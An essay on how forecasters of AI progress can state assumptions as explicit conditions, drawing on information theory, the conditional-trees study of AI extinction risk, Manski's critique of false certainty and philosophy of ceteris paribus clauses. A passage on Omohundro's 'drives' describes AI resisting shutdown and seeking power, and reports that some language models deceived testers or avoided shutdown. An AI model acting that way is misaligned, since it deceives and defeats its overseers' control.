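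Most psychologists call this overconfidence. The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern think they are too quick to conclude this, because people may give narrow answers to be informative. Their explanation fits the group that imagined talking to a friend. It fits less well with the people who were clearly told to be 95% sure, unless they ignored the instructions. Either way, a reader should check how often the same forecaster's earlier ranges were right before trusting a stated 95%.

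People give vaguer answers when they know less. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) had students answer each of 40 questions with both a narrow and a wide range, then choose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. They found that the students balanced accuracy against informativeness, and suggest that people might follow a simple rule of giving the most precise answer they are, say, 90% sure of. They also cite a study of witnesses to a filmed robbery, whose statements were about 90% accurate both soon afterwards and forty days later. The witnesses had forgotten details and made up for it by being vaguer. A forecaster who knew less and less could maintain a steady success rate in the same way, by making vaguer forecasts.

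Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that that rule fails when people know too little to give an answer that is both precise enough to be worth giving and likely enough to be right. Participants in this position often gave an informative answer that they were not confident in, but they could avoid the conflict by answering "don't know" if that was allowed. A forecaster may face the same choice when a journalist presses them for the year AGI will arrive.

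Her audience may also push her towards a narrow answer. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners reward an informative forecast as soon as they hear it, but can reward an accurate one only once they know the outcome. Teigen (2022) writes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that precision can also make a speaker sound more expert, if anyone could plausibly know the answer so exactly.

### How conditions can add information

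Stating an assumption as a condition reduces the set of futures that a forecast covers. But two conditional forecasts, one for if the assumption holds and one for if it doesn't, can give readers more information than a single unconditional forecast.

Suppose the forecaster publishes only P(B) = 0.50. Her readers can't tell whether she thinks a slowdown matters. She might believe that B has an even chance whatever governments do, or that a slowdown would make B impossible and B otherwise has a five in six chance, since 0.6 × 5/6 is also 0.50. If she instead publishes P(A) = 0.6, P(B given A) = 0.7 and P(B given not-A) = 0.2, readers can work out the 50% and revise it if they learn whether there will be a slowdown.

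Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, shows how much this is worth. Entropy is the average number of bits that someone will gain by learning the answer to a question. If B has a 70% chance, learning that it happened brings 0.51 bits and learning that it did not brings 1.74. The average is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits. A 20% chance leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and a 50% chance leaves 1.00, the most that a yes-or-no question can have. (The claim "B" also carries 1.00 bit, but that is the information in asserting B outright. Here it is what the forecaster still doesn't know.)

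Once she knows whether A is true, her average uncertainty about B is

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.82 bits

This is 0.18 bits less than before. The reduction would be zero if a slowdown made no difference to B, and 0.61 bits if it made B impossible, as in the second case above. Readers' uncertainty about B falls only when they learn whether A is true. Until then they are just as unsure as someone who was told "50%", but they are better prepared to revise their estimate.

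The reduction is also an average. Particular news can leave a forecaster less sure than she was, although she can't expect news to do so on average if her probabilities are consistent. In the futures without a slowdown, the chance of B was 40% if spending on computing stayed flat and 85% if it grew. If she already knows that nobody will slow AI down, she gives B a 70% chance, and her uncertainty is 0.88 bits. Learning that spending will stay flat lowers the chance to 40%, which is closer to even, so her uncertainty rises to 0.97 bits. Learning that it will grow cuts her uncertainty to 0.61 bits. Growth is twice as likely as flat spending, so her uncertainty after learning which will happen averages 0.73 bits.

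All this requires the full set of figures. "70% given A" on its own does not even give readers P(B).

### Choosing which conditions to state

A forecaster cannot give a separate forecast for every event that might matter, so she can choose which ones to use as conditions by asking how far each would move her forecast and how likely it is to do so. Entropy combines these two quantities. The table compares A with two other invented conditions for a forecaster who initially gives B a 50% chance.

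| Condition | Chance | B if it holds | B if it fails | Information about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deliberately slows frontier AI down | 60% | 70% | 20% | 0.18 bits |
| A war destroys most advanced chip factories | 2% | 5% | 51% | 0.015 bits |
| The governing party loses the next US presidential election | 50% | 52% | 48% | 0.001 bits |

A war would change the forecast more than a slowdown would, but a war is so unlikely that knowing in advance whether one will happen is worth, on average, about a twelfth as much as knowing whether a slowdown will. The election is as uncertain as an event can be, but its result barely affects the forecast. A slowdown is both uncertain and important, so it makes sense to give one forecast with a slowdown and one without.

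This is also why a forecaster can leave most of her assumptions unstated. Each is so likely to hold that readers would learn very little from a separate forecast for its failure. But many small risks can add up, as they did for the ten assumptions with a 90% chance each, so she should allow for them together in her unconditional figure.

A condition can score high on this measure without causing the outcome, so a high-scoring condition is a useful early sign but not necessarily a useful policy.

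### The conditional-trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this way of choosing conditions on a much harder question, whether AI will cause human extinction. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the world's population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. For some events, that chance assumed that another event on the list had happened first. The result is a "conditional tree", a diagram of events leading towards extinction, with a figure for how much each would raise or lower its probability.

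The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to grade. One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of basic rights, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if the event happened and if it did not.

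McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her view of extinction. A question about an event that would change her view greatly but will almost certainly not happen scores low. They also express the value as a percentage of the highest value any question could have. This percentage can be read as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. If uncertainty is measured in bits, the question about a slowdown would score 18% for B in the running example.

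They compared 13 of their own questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than any platform question. The highest-scoring, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.34%. The question about basic rights scored 3.55%, and one about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%. The highest-scoring platform question, on the success of efforts to control superhuman AI, scored 0.28%, and a famous bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test scored 0.27%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

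The comparison favours the interview questions, because the researchers designed them to bear on extinction. Platforms usually pick questions that people find interesting in themselves, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Only eight people rated the questions, they were working with very small probabilities, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a popular question can be a poor choice of condition. Even the best question scored low, as these superforecasters expected it to remove only about a sixteenth of their uncertainty.

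The most useful condition to state also depends on who will read the forecast. The experts learned most from questions about concrete harms and about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Concrete harms also mattered to the superforecasters, but alignment mattered less. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, on a related study by the Institute, describes a similar split. People worried about AI would change their minds mostly because of developments in alignment research, and sceptics mostly because of lethal technologies or demonstrations of harmful AI. A forecaster who wants to be useful to both groups may need to state different conditions for each.

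The Institute has since opened some of the questions to the public through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where anyone can forecast extinction, four of the most informative earlier events, and extinction given that each of those events does or does not happen. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a reader can also put her own probabilities into someone else's tree to see where they disagree. The Institute's 2025 survey with METR also relied on conditional questions.

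All these scores depend on what forecasters say they would think if an event happened. Their actual reactions may be stronger or weaker than they expect. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

### Information and usefulness

Bits measure how much a forecaster learns, but that information may not help someone make a decision. Suppose a college would close its programming course only if B had more than an 80% chance. Learning whether there will be a slowdown would move the college's estimate from 50% to either 70% or 20%. It would keep the course in both cases, so the 0.18 bits have no value for this decision.

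Another college would lose $4 million if it keeps the course and AI takes over all the coding, or $6 million if it closes the course and AI does not. If there is a 50% chance that AI does, the college should keep the course, with an expected loss of $2 million. If the college could first find out whether there will be a slowdown, it would keep the course if there will be one, with a 20% chance of losing $4 million, and otherwise close it, with a 30% chance of losing $6 million. Its expected loss would fall to $1.4 million, so the same 0.18 bits are worth $600,000 to this college.

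Bits also don't measure what is at stake. If extinction has a 1% chance, the uncertainty about it is only 0.08 bits, so finding out whether it will happen would provide less than half as much information as A provides about B, though few people would think it less important. McCaslin and colleagues' percentage partly corrects for this by measuring each question against the total uncertainty about extinction, but it still doesn't measure whether an answer would change what anyone should do.

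Two forecasts can contain the same information but differ in usefulness. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they saw the chance of winds above 20 knots and far more when they saw the chance of winds below 20 knots, although either figure can be worked out from the other.

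Raftery distinguishes five kinds of user. Some have too little at stake to need probabilities, some want a general sense of the uncertainty, some want to know whether a change is unusual, and some want to limit the risk of a bad outcome. Only the fifth kind puts a cost on every outcome and calculates the best decision, as the colleges did.

The International Whaling Commission was in the group that wanted to limit a risk. It had to set a quota for Inuit hunters without letting the stock of bowhead whales decline. Raftery and his colleagues calculated a full range of probabilities for how many whales the hunters could take safely, but the commission used just one figure from it, the number that the true safe catch had a 5% chance of falling below, and set the quota slightly under that. Its scientists had considered formally weighing harms against benefits, but saw no prospect of agreement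 on how the loss of a whale compared with the benefit to an Inuit community. Governments may find it just as hard to agree on how much would be lost by delaying AI for a year. If they can agree on how much risk to accept, a forecaster can help them most by giving the probability of the outcome they want to avoid, with and without a slowdown.

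## Unstated assumptions and what happens when they are stated

An analyst with little evidence can still reach a definite answer if she assumes enough. Under what the economist Charles Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions about the same data give stronger but less believable conclusions. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, complains that policy analysts often assume far more than they can defend and then report a single figure as though it were certain.

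### What assumptions buy

Suppose a company asks all its employees whether they use AI at work, and 80% answer. Half of those say yes, which is 40% of the whole staff. If none of the employees who didn't answer use AI, the true share is 40%, and if all of them do, it is 60%. Getting a narrower range from this survey requires an assumption about the employees who didn't answer.

| Assumption about the silent employees | Share of all employees who use AI |
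|---|---|
| None | 40% to 60% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them use it | 46% to 54% |
| Between 40% and 60% of them use it | 48% to 52% |
| Exactly half of them use it, like those who answered | 50% |

Each assumption in the table implies the ones above it. For example, if exactly half of the silent employees use AI, then between 40% and 60% of them do. An assumption can't be more likely to be true than something it implies, so in this case Manski's law follows from logic alone. When neither of two assumptions implies the other, people have to judge for themselves which is more credible, and Manski accepts that they often disagree.

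If the company asked more people in the same way and a fifth of them also stayed silent, the range would still be 20 points wide. Manski (2025) points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that better data can ease the problem. If the company tracked down half of the silent employees and found that half of those used AI, the range would shrink to between 45% and 55% without any assumption. Nobody can collect data from 2030, so forecasters have to rely more on assumptions.

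The same arithmetic gave the range of 42% to 82% in the running example, where the 40 futures with a slowdown are like the silent employees. Statisticians say that data are "missing at random" when the missing answers do not differ systematically from the rest. A reader who hears "70%, assuming no slowdown" and remembers only "70%" has in effect assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the futures with a slowdown do not differ systematically from the others.

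In election polls, the people who do not answer far outnumber those who do. Dominitz and Manski (2024) examined a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, or about 1.4%. Of those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. That margin covers only chance in who ends up in the sample, assuming that the 98.6% who were not interviewed have the same preferences as those who were.

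With no assumption about nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski put Trump's share at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. If between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents favoured Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If their support for him was lower than respondents' by no more than ten points, the estimate becomes 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1, and his lead disappears. These margins are roughly the largest error each assumption allows, while the 2.5 points is a conventional 95% margin. Pollsters usually adjust their results to match the population's mix of ages, education and so on, but this removes the problem only if nonrespondents vote like respondents in the same group.

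A poll that could be wrong by 49 points is useless, so some assumptions are necessary. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, warn against both unfounded certainty and ignoring credible information. Someone who refuses to assume anything will think almost every outcome is possible, including many she has good reason to rule out.

### Single figures for Congress

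The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how bills before the US Congress would affect the federal budget. In March 2010 it estimated that President Obama's health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The figure depended on how insurers, employers, doctors and patients would react to dozens of changes in the law, but the CBO's 25-page letter gave no range for it. The letter did give a range for the following decade, between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. Manski thought it unreasonable to express uncertainty about the second decade but not the first. He cited the economist Alan Auerbach, who said that for similar estimates of tax changes, one could often honestly report half or twice the published figure.

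Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, published an estimate that the reform would *raise* deficits by $562 billion. The two figures were $700 billion apart, and neither came with a range. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes". The figures differed because Holtz-Eakin had made different assumptions, not because he had found a mistake in the CBO's arithmetic. People who saw only the two totals could choose between them only by deciding whom to trust. Later deficits could not show which estimate was right, because nobody can observe what they would have been without the reform.

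Manski suggested that the CBO publish a low and a high estimate for each bill. Holtz-Eakin told him that Congress would be highly displeased. Other economists have told Manski that clients want a single number and can't cope with a range. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) finds little evidence that people in general can't deal with uncertainty. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts with a spread of probabilities since 1996, and British government departments have had to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

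In 2017 the CBO estimated that a bill to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act would cut deficits by $337 billion. It warned that people's reactions were hard to predict and said it had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes. But it gave no range, so a member of Congress could not tell whether the savings might be as low as $300 billion or as low as zero.

Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin had used a more informative approach in a 1998 study of whether sending all young offenders in Utah to residential institutions would lead to more reoffending than sending none. With no assumptions about how judges chose sentences, the data showed little. If judges were already choosing the sentence that made each offender least likely to reoffend, the data suggested that confining everyone would increase reoffending. If judges were confining only the offenders they considered high-risk,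 the data suggested that confining everyone would reduce it. Manski and Nagin reported all three results, so a reader who knew how Utah's judges behaved could tell which one applied.

### From premise to condition

Under Manski's law, assuming more makes a conclusion stronger but less credible. Armstrong and colleagues describe what looks like the opposite effect, in which stating a hidden assumption makes a forecast weaker but more credible, because the forecast no longer covers the futures where the assumption fails.

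Manski's law describes what happens when an analyst relies on more premises, while Armstrong and colleagues describe what happens when she turns a premise she has already used into a condition. An analyst at the company could report, "Half of our employees use AI at work." Her premise is that the employees who did not answer are like those who did, so if it is false, her conclusion may be false too. She could instead state the premise as a condition and report, "If the employees who did not answer are like those who did, half of our employees use AI at work." This statement follows from the survey by arithmetic and is certain to be true if the answers were honest, but her manager still does not know how many employees use AI.

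In the running example, "AI will do all the coding by 2030" is wrong in 50 of the 100 futures. Adding the condition "if nobody slows it down" cuts this to 18, but the forecast no longer covers the eight futures where AI does all the coding despite a slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues are therefore right that the new forecast is more likely to be true, provided we do not count it as wrong when its condition is not met.

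Revealing an assumption can also make a forecast less believable if the forecast itself stays the same. A reader who accepted "AI will do all the coding by 2030" on trust might also think a slowdown is likely. When she learns that the forecaster assumed there would be no slowdown, she will have less confidence in the forecast.

### Extracting a testable claim

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) sets out a method for examining predictions about AI. Armstrong and colleagues later applied it to several famous cases. The first step is to turn a prediction into a claim that evidence could disprove. This can be as simple as finding out what a word means. If someone predicts an AI "Omega point" in 2040, a grader has to know what would count as one.

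Philosophical arguments take more work to turn into testable predictions. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognize the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that amounts to "nobody can prove this statement within this system". It is not clear what a machine would have to fail at to prove Lucas right. Armstrong and Sotala extract a more modest prediction from his argument: self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with. Lucas might not have accepted this summary of his view. Armstrong and Sotala think such disagreement need not matter, but they warn critics not to exaggerate arguments they dislike or water down those they favour.

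Stating a claim's assumptions can narrow it a great deal. Bruce Edmonds argued that there is no universal intelligence that outperforms all others in every circumstance. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of solving problems beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if a program has to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every possible continuation counts equally, then any rule for guessing will be right half the time. Edmonds's conclusion does not rule out AI, because people do not face all possible problems equally often. As Armstrong and Sotala point out, his argument allows for a program that beats every human being in every situation that any human being will ever encounter.

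A different assumption about which problems count gives a different answer. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as average performance over a huge range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. On this definition, one program can be more intelligent than another overall. Dominitz and Manski object that they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real. Legg and Hutter can rank all possible minds only because they make a stronger assumption than Edmonds's critics need, as Manski's law would lead us to expect.

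We can't infer much from either theory about which machines people can build. A single language model can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, which does not contradict Edmonds.

Making a claim testable may also make it less useful. Manski criticizes economists who give a precise answer to a less important question when they cannot give a credible answer about a policy. A forecaster might do the same by replacing "AI will do all the coding" with "AI will score 95% on a coding test". The second claim is easier to grade, but a company deciding how many programmers to hire would still want to know whether the first is true.

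### Finding the hidden assumptions

Once the claim is clear, the next step is to work out what else must be true for the argument to succeed. Lucas's argument, for example, applies to an ideal reasoner that can prove everything its rules allow. Real computers have limited time and memory, and people contradict themselves without their reasoning collapsing. Lucas therefore had to assume that a real computer program would be more like the ideal reasoner than like a person. Once this assumption is stated, people who disagree about his conclusion can argue about it directly.

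Armstrong and colleagues give a longer example, Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would develop certain "drives", whatever goal its designers had given it. An AI whose only goal was to win at chess would try to improve itself, prevent people from switching it off and acquire more resources, because each would help it win more games.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish the claim that AIs *could* develop such drives from the claim that they *very likely would*. They consider the first almost certainly true, because Omohundro shows how each step would help an AI achieve its goal. The second needs several more assumptions.

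One of Omohundro's unstated assumptions concerns humans, who are intelligent but often do not seek power or try to become more rational. He must assume either that AIs would have different motives from these people or that these people would develop the same drives if they became superintelligent.

Another unstated assumption lies behind Omohundro's prediction that AIs will turn themselves into "expected utility maximisers", which score every outcome and choose the action with the highest average score. He relies on a theorem that an agent whose decisions don't fit this pattern can be tricked into giving things away for nothing. People's decisions don't fit it either, yet they don't lose everything. An AI might also decide against changing because a simple scoring system could leave out something it values. So Omohundro must assume that the danger of being exploited outweighs the disadvantages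 of changing.

He must also assume that realistic AIs will be similar enough for one prediction to cover nearly all of them, and that their drives will be strong enough to override everything else. Armstrong and colleagues think both could be true if AIs have fairly simple goals.

If we state these assumptions as conditions, we get a claim stronger than "could" but weaker than an unconditional "very likely would". For example, an AI with a simple goal, in a competitive environment where others exploit its mistakes, will very likely try to protect itself and gain power. A designer learns more from this than from "could", which would be true even if only one AI in a million behaved this way. She also learns what to look at in her own system. Even "could" is a useful warning if she can easily check for the behaviour.

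When Armstrong and colleagues were writing, nobody had an AI to test this on. In safety tests since then, some language models have deceived people or tried to avoid shutdown so that they could complete a task. This supports the claim that AIs could behave as Omohundro described, but a test designed to provoke such behaviour does not show how common it would be. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, so it is less clear than it seemed in 2014 that advanced AIs would have simple goals.

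### Changing history

Some forecasts extend a past pattern without explaining what causes it, so critics have no chain of reasoning to search for gaps. For these forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala propose a "counterfactual resiliency check". A critic imagines a slightly different history, changing anything the model ignores, and asks whether the pattern would still have held.

Armstrong and colleagues try this on a model by the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that humanity has passed through a series of revolutions, including the development of farming and then industry, and that their timing can be used to predict when the next one will come and how fast growth will be afterwards. Armstrong's group thinks these revolutions could easily have come at other times. A different climate might have delayed farming, and Europe might have industrialized later without its large coal reserves.

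The purpose of stating a model's assumptions is to find out what else someone who accepts the model has to believe. Suppose a historian thinks that the industrial revolution depended on Protestantism, which in turn depended on the accident of Martin Luther's life. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that anyone who accepts Hanson's model must think either that Protestantism was bound to arise or that industry did not need it, but they do not conclude that Hanson is wrong.

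Hanson could answer that his model does not require the revolutions to have happened on particular dates. If farming had come later, he would have used the later date and made a different forecast. But he would still have to assume that the gaps between revolutions followed the same pattern, and the critic can ask why they should. World economic growth has not yet jumped to a new rate, so his forecast remains untested.

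Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and Sotala found it hard to imagine a recent history in which technological civilization survived but the law failed. They concluded that it depends mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

A narrower claim can also pass the check when a broad one fails it. Armstrong and colleagues applied the check to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's single law of accelerating change, which covered computing, technology in general and the evolution of life. They rejected the general law because a meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years, but they thought the part about computing was as robust as Moore's law.

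Since then, making transistors smaller has become slower and more expensive, although the market economy has survived and there has been no catastrophe on the scale Armstrong and Sotala had in mind. The law also depended on how small a transistor can be. The check was unlikely to reveal this assumption, because it involved imagining a different past with the same physics. Armstrong and Sotala did wonder whether the law would carry over to new chip technologies, but the check could not answer that question.

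Many forecasters who used Moore's law predicted that AI would arrive when computers matched the processing power of the brain. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this would follow only if AI required no new insights, an assumption that forecasters often did not argue for. The forecasters have turned out to be partly right. Much of the progress since 2012 has come from more computing power, but some has come from new ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

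### Who decides which assumptions are hidden?

Armstrong and colleagues allow critics to attribute assumptions to forecasters who were not aware of making them. They also admit that finding assumptions is more an art than a science. This gives critics a lot of freedom, because there is usually more than one way to fill a gap in an argument.

Suppose someone says, "AI is getting better at coding very quickly, so it will do all the coding by 2030." A critic could reply that she is assuming progress will continue at its present speed, and then point to signs that it is slowing. But if progress at half that speed would be enough, the critic has refuted an assumption that the forecast did not need. It is fairer to look for the weakest assumption that would make the argument work. The critic can also ask the forecaster whether she would change her mind if the assumption were false, though she may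 not know, as the AI Futures Project's confusion over its own dates showed.

The critic cannot ask dead forecasters what they assumed, and if she knows what happened, that may influence which assumptions she finds. Armstrong and colleagues faced both problems with the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organizers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves.

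Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organizers relied on their success with other hard problems and on the idea that what is easy for people would be easy for machines. The organizers must also have assumed that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary, because a leading computer of the time, the IBM 701, had only 73,728 bits (about nine kilobytes) of memory. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this reconstruction is subjective and do not claim to know what the organizers were thinking.

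According to a 2014 paper, nobody had yet completed the tasks in the proposal. Language models now do many of them, using computers with millions of times as much memory as the IBM 701. The organizers seem to have been wrong about how much time and computing power they would need, but much less wrong about what machines could eventually do. A critic in 1980 might reasonably have blamed the failure on the assumption that machines could do these tasks at all.

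### Knowing when to stop

A critic can always find another assumption. Armstrong and Sotala warn that a prediction can end up as "a hundred page mess of over-detailed special cases". They recommend adding no more assumptions once all or most of the people involved agree that those listed are the real sources of their disagreement.

If assumptions are to become conditions of a forecast, the forecaster would do better to state only the few that people dispute. A forecast with a hundred independent conditions would probably be void even if each had a 99% chance of holding.

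People who list only the assumptions they dispute may miss a false one that they all share. In the 1950s, many AI researchers would have agreed that a machine able to do advanced mathematics should soon be able to understand a simple conversation. A list of their disputed assumptions would have left this one out.

An outsider may be more likely to question such an assumption. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and argued that computers could not cope with ambiguous language or use context as people do. Armstrong and colleagues think people at the time had good reason to trust the experts over him, but he was right about how hard these problems were. He was also overconfident, suggesting that digital computers were close to their limits and that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines. This depended on his own assumption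 that programmers would not find new methods, but they did over the following decades.

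## Caveats that protect a forecast from failing

A forecaster who can't list everything that might go wrong can cover it all with "barring surprises". Suppose she writes, "Barring surprises, AI will do all the coding by 2030." In the running example, AI fails to do so in 50 of the 100 futures. If she counts only a deliberate slowdown as a surprise, she is still wrong in 18 of those 50. If she also counts recessions and chip shortages, she is wrong in fewer. If she counts anything that stops AI from doing all the coding, she is wrong in none, and her forecast is as uninformative as "AGI will arrive at some time or never". Readers can't tell which of these she means, and she may not have decided.

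### False or empty

Philosophers of science know this problem from generalizations such as "when demand for a product rises, its price rises". That is false as stated, because a government may have fixed the price, so economists add "ceteris paribus", Latin for "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes the resulting dilemma, which Marc Lange formulated in 1993 and credited to Carl Hempel. The generalization is false without the clause, but with it the claim may mean only that the price rises unless it doesn't. Listing the exceptions often fails too. "Birds can fly" has exceptions for penguins, chicks and birds with broken wings, and somebody can always think of another.

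*Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith, 2002) argues that an open-ended caveat makes a claim impossible to test. If the claim is "other things being equal, smoking causes cancer", we can't predict that a man who smokes will get cancer, because other things may not be equal. We can't even predict that he has a 10% chance of it, because the caveat doesn't specify how often other things fail to be equal. If we could check whether they were equal, we could write that check into the claim and drop the caveat.

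Earman and colleagues don't think an oncologist who says this is talking nonsense. She can say that smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, and that compounds in smoke make normal cells turn cancerous at a higher rate than usual. Scientists can test both statements, and her sentence may be a loose summary of them. Likewise, a forecaster may use "barring surprises" as a loose way of saying 70% or 95%, in which case the forecaster could give the number instead.

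"Other things being equal" also has a more literal meaning that causes less trouble. "Other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in her blood is more likely to crash" compares two drivers who are otherwise alike. An experiment can test such a claim by assigning people to groups at random, which balances the other factors, even unknown ones. A forecaster could say in this sense that more spending on chips would bring automated coding sooner, but that comparison leaves open whether AI will do all the coding by 2030.

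### Replacing an endless list

An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be next year assumes that no large unknown body is near it and that no force except gravity matters. Hempel called this kind of assumption a proviso. It concerns one application of a theory, and it amounts to the claim that the astronomer has taken into account everything that matters in this case.

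Earman and colleagues warn against treating provisos as ceteris paribus clauses hidden in the laws. If an unknown body pulls a planet off course, the prediction fails, but Newton's laws may still be right. A forecaster can similarly say that her model of AI progress was sound but a war disrupted that progress. She may be right about the model, but if she published an unconditional forecast that AI would do all the coding by 2030, the forecast was still wrong.

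The astronomer can also state her proviso precisely, as the condition that any other forces are too weak, compared with gravity, to spoil the accuracy she wants. Lange had argued that nobody could list every exception to the rule that a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature. Someone might be hammering one end of the bar, for example, or might have encased it in something rigid. Earman and colleagues similarly reply that a physicist can cover all these exceptions with the single condition that nothing outside the bar is pushing or pulling on its surface.

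Forecasters can sometimes do this too. A list like "unless there is a war, a trade embargo, a bankruptcy or a fire at a chip factory" could go on indefinitely, but these events would all matter mainly by leaving AI companies short of computing power. A forecaster could instead write "if the leading AI company's computing power at least doubles every year until 2030", which a grader could check without knowing what had caused a shortfall. The condition would not cover every risk. For example, a law against using AI to write software would not reduce computing power. She could add a second condition for that or allow for the risk in her probability.

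Lange (2002) defends some open-ended clauses. In his example, a non-aristocrat could not become an officer in the eighteenth-century British navy unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, committed fraud, showed exceptional gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". Most people can tell that blackmailing an admiral would resemble the listed exceptions and that being tall would not. Lange contrasts such cases with a runner who claims that she can run a four-minute mile but reveals another exception each time she fails, first for this track and then for sunny Tuesdays in March. Her listeners soon realize that she has not committed herself to anything.

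According to Lange, scientists in an established field learn during their training which disturbances count. An economist need not mention that a giant comet would upset the law of supply, because comets hit too rarely to matter for her purposes. People who forecast AI have much less of this shared training. Some would call a two-year chip shortage a surprise, and others an ordinary setback that any forecast should allow for. A forecaster can check whether people read her caveat the same way by showing it to two colleagues with a list of ten possible events and asking each separately which events would trigger it. If they disagree about half of the events, the caveat has no agreed meaning.

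### Explaining the exceptions

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a different way out of the dilemma in 1995. They compared a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Anyone who uses one promises to explain every exception by an interfering factor that is independent of the generalization, and if she can't, the cheque bounces. There must be evidence for that factor besides the exception itself. The generalization must also explain at least some of what happens.

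Astronomers have blamed failed predictions on unseen planets, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier attributed the error to an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune near the place he had calculated. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The oddity turned out to be a real failure of Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's theory replaced.

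A caveat should excuse a failed forecast only if there is evidence, other than the failure, that the caveat applies. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will be able to do all the coding by 2030, and when it can't, she says that researchers lost their enthusiasm. If her only evidence for the loss of enthusiasm is the lack of progress, she hasn't explained why the forecast failed. A recession would be a better excuse, because national income figures would show it whether or not AI could write software.

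But absurd claims can still meet the requirement. Many white substances are safe to eat, and each exception has a well-supported chemical explanation. Earman and colleagues point out that this is no evidence for "other things being equal, white substances are safe to eat". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who showed that Pietroski and Rey's conditions require little more than that every outcome has some cause that we can identify independently. By that standard, "other things being equal, a person who looks to the right will see a kangaroo" is true, because whenever there is no kangaroo, something explains its absence.

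Forecasters can usually explain why a forecast failed. Suppose one writes, "Barring surprises, AI will do all the coding by 2030," and another writes, "Barring surprises, it won't." The first can point to a real recession if AI falls short, and the second can point to a real but unexpected invention if it succeeds. Being able to explain a failure therefore doesn't show that a forecaster had any insight. To show that, the first forecaster would also need evidence that the recession made the difference, and that AI usually progresses as she expected when there is no recession. If she had that evidence in advance, she could have used it to give a probability.

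### Experts whose forecasts failed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran two studies of how professional observers of world politics explain their failures. He reported them in a 1998 paper subtitled *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*.

Some experts believed in general theories of history, for example that when one state threatens to become too powerful, others unite against it. On that theory, Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock presented such experts with ways history might have gone differently, such as Germany winning the Battle of Britain if Goering had kept attacking airfields and radar stations. An expert could object that the change was impossible, that it would not have had the effect described, or that it would have made no difference in the long run. Experts raised all three objections more often when the alternative history threatened a theory they held. They were most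 likely to say that the change would have made no difference in the long run and least likely to say that it was impossible.

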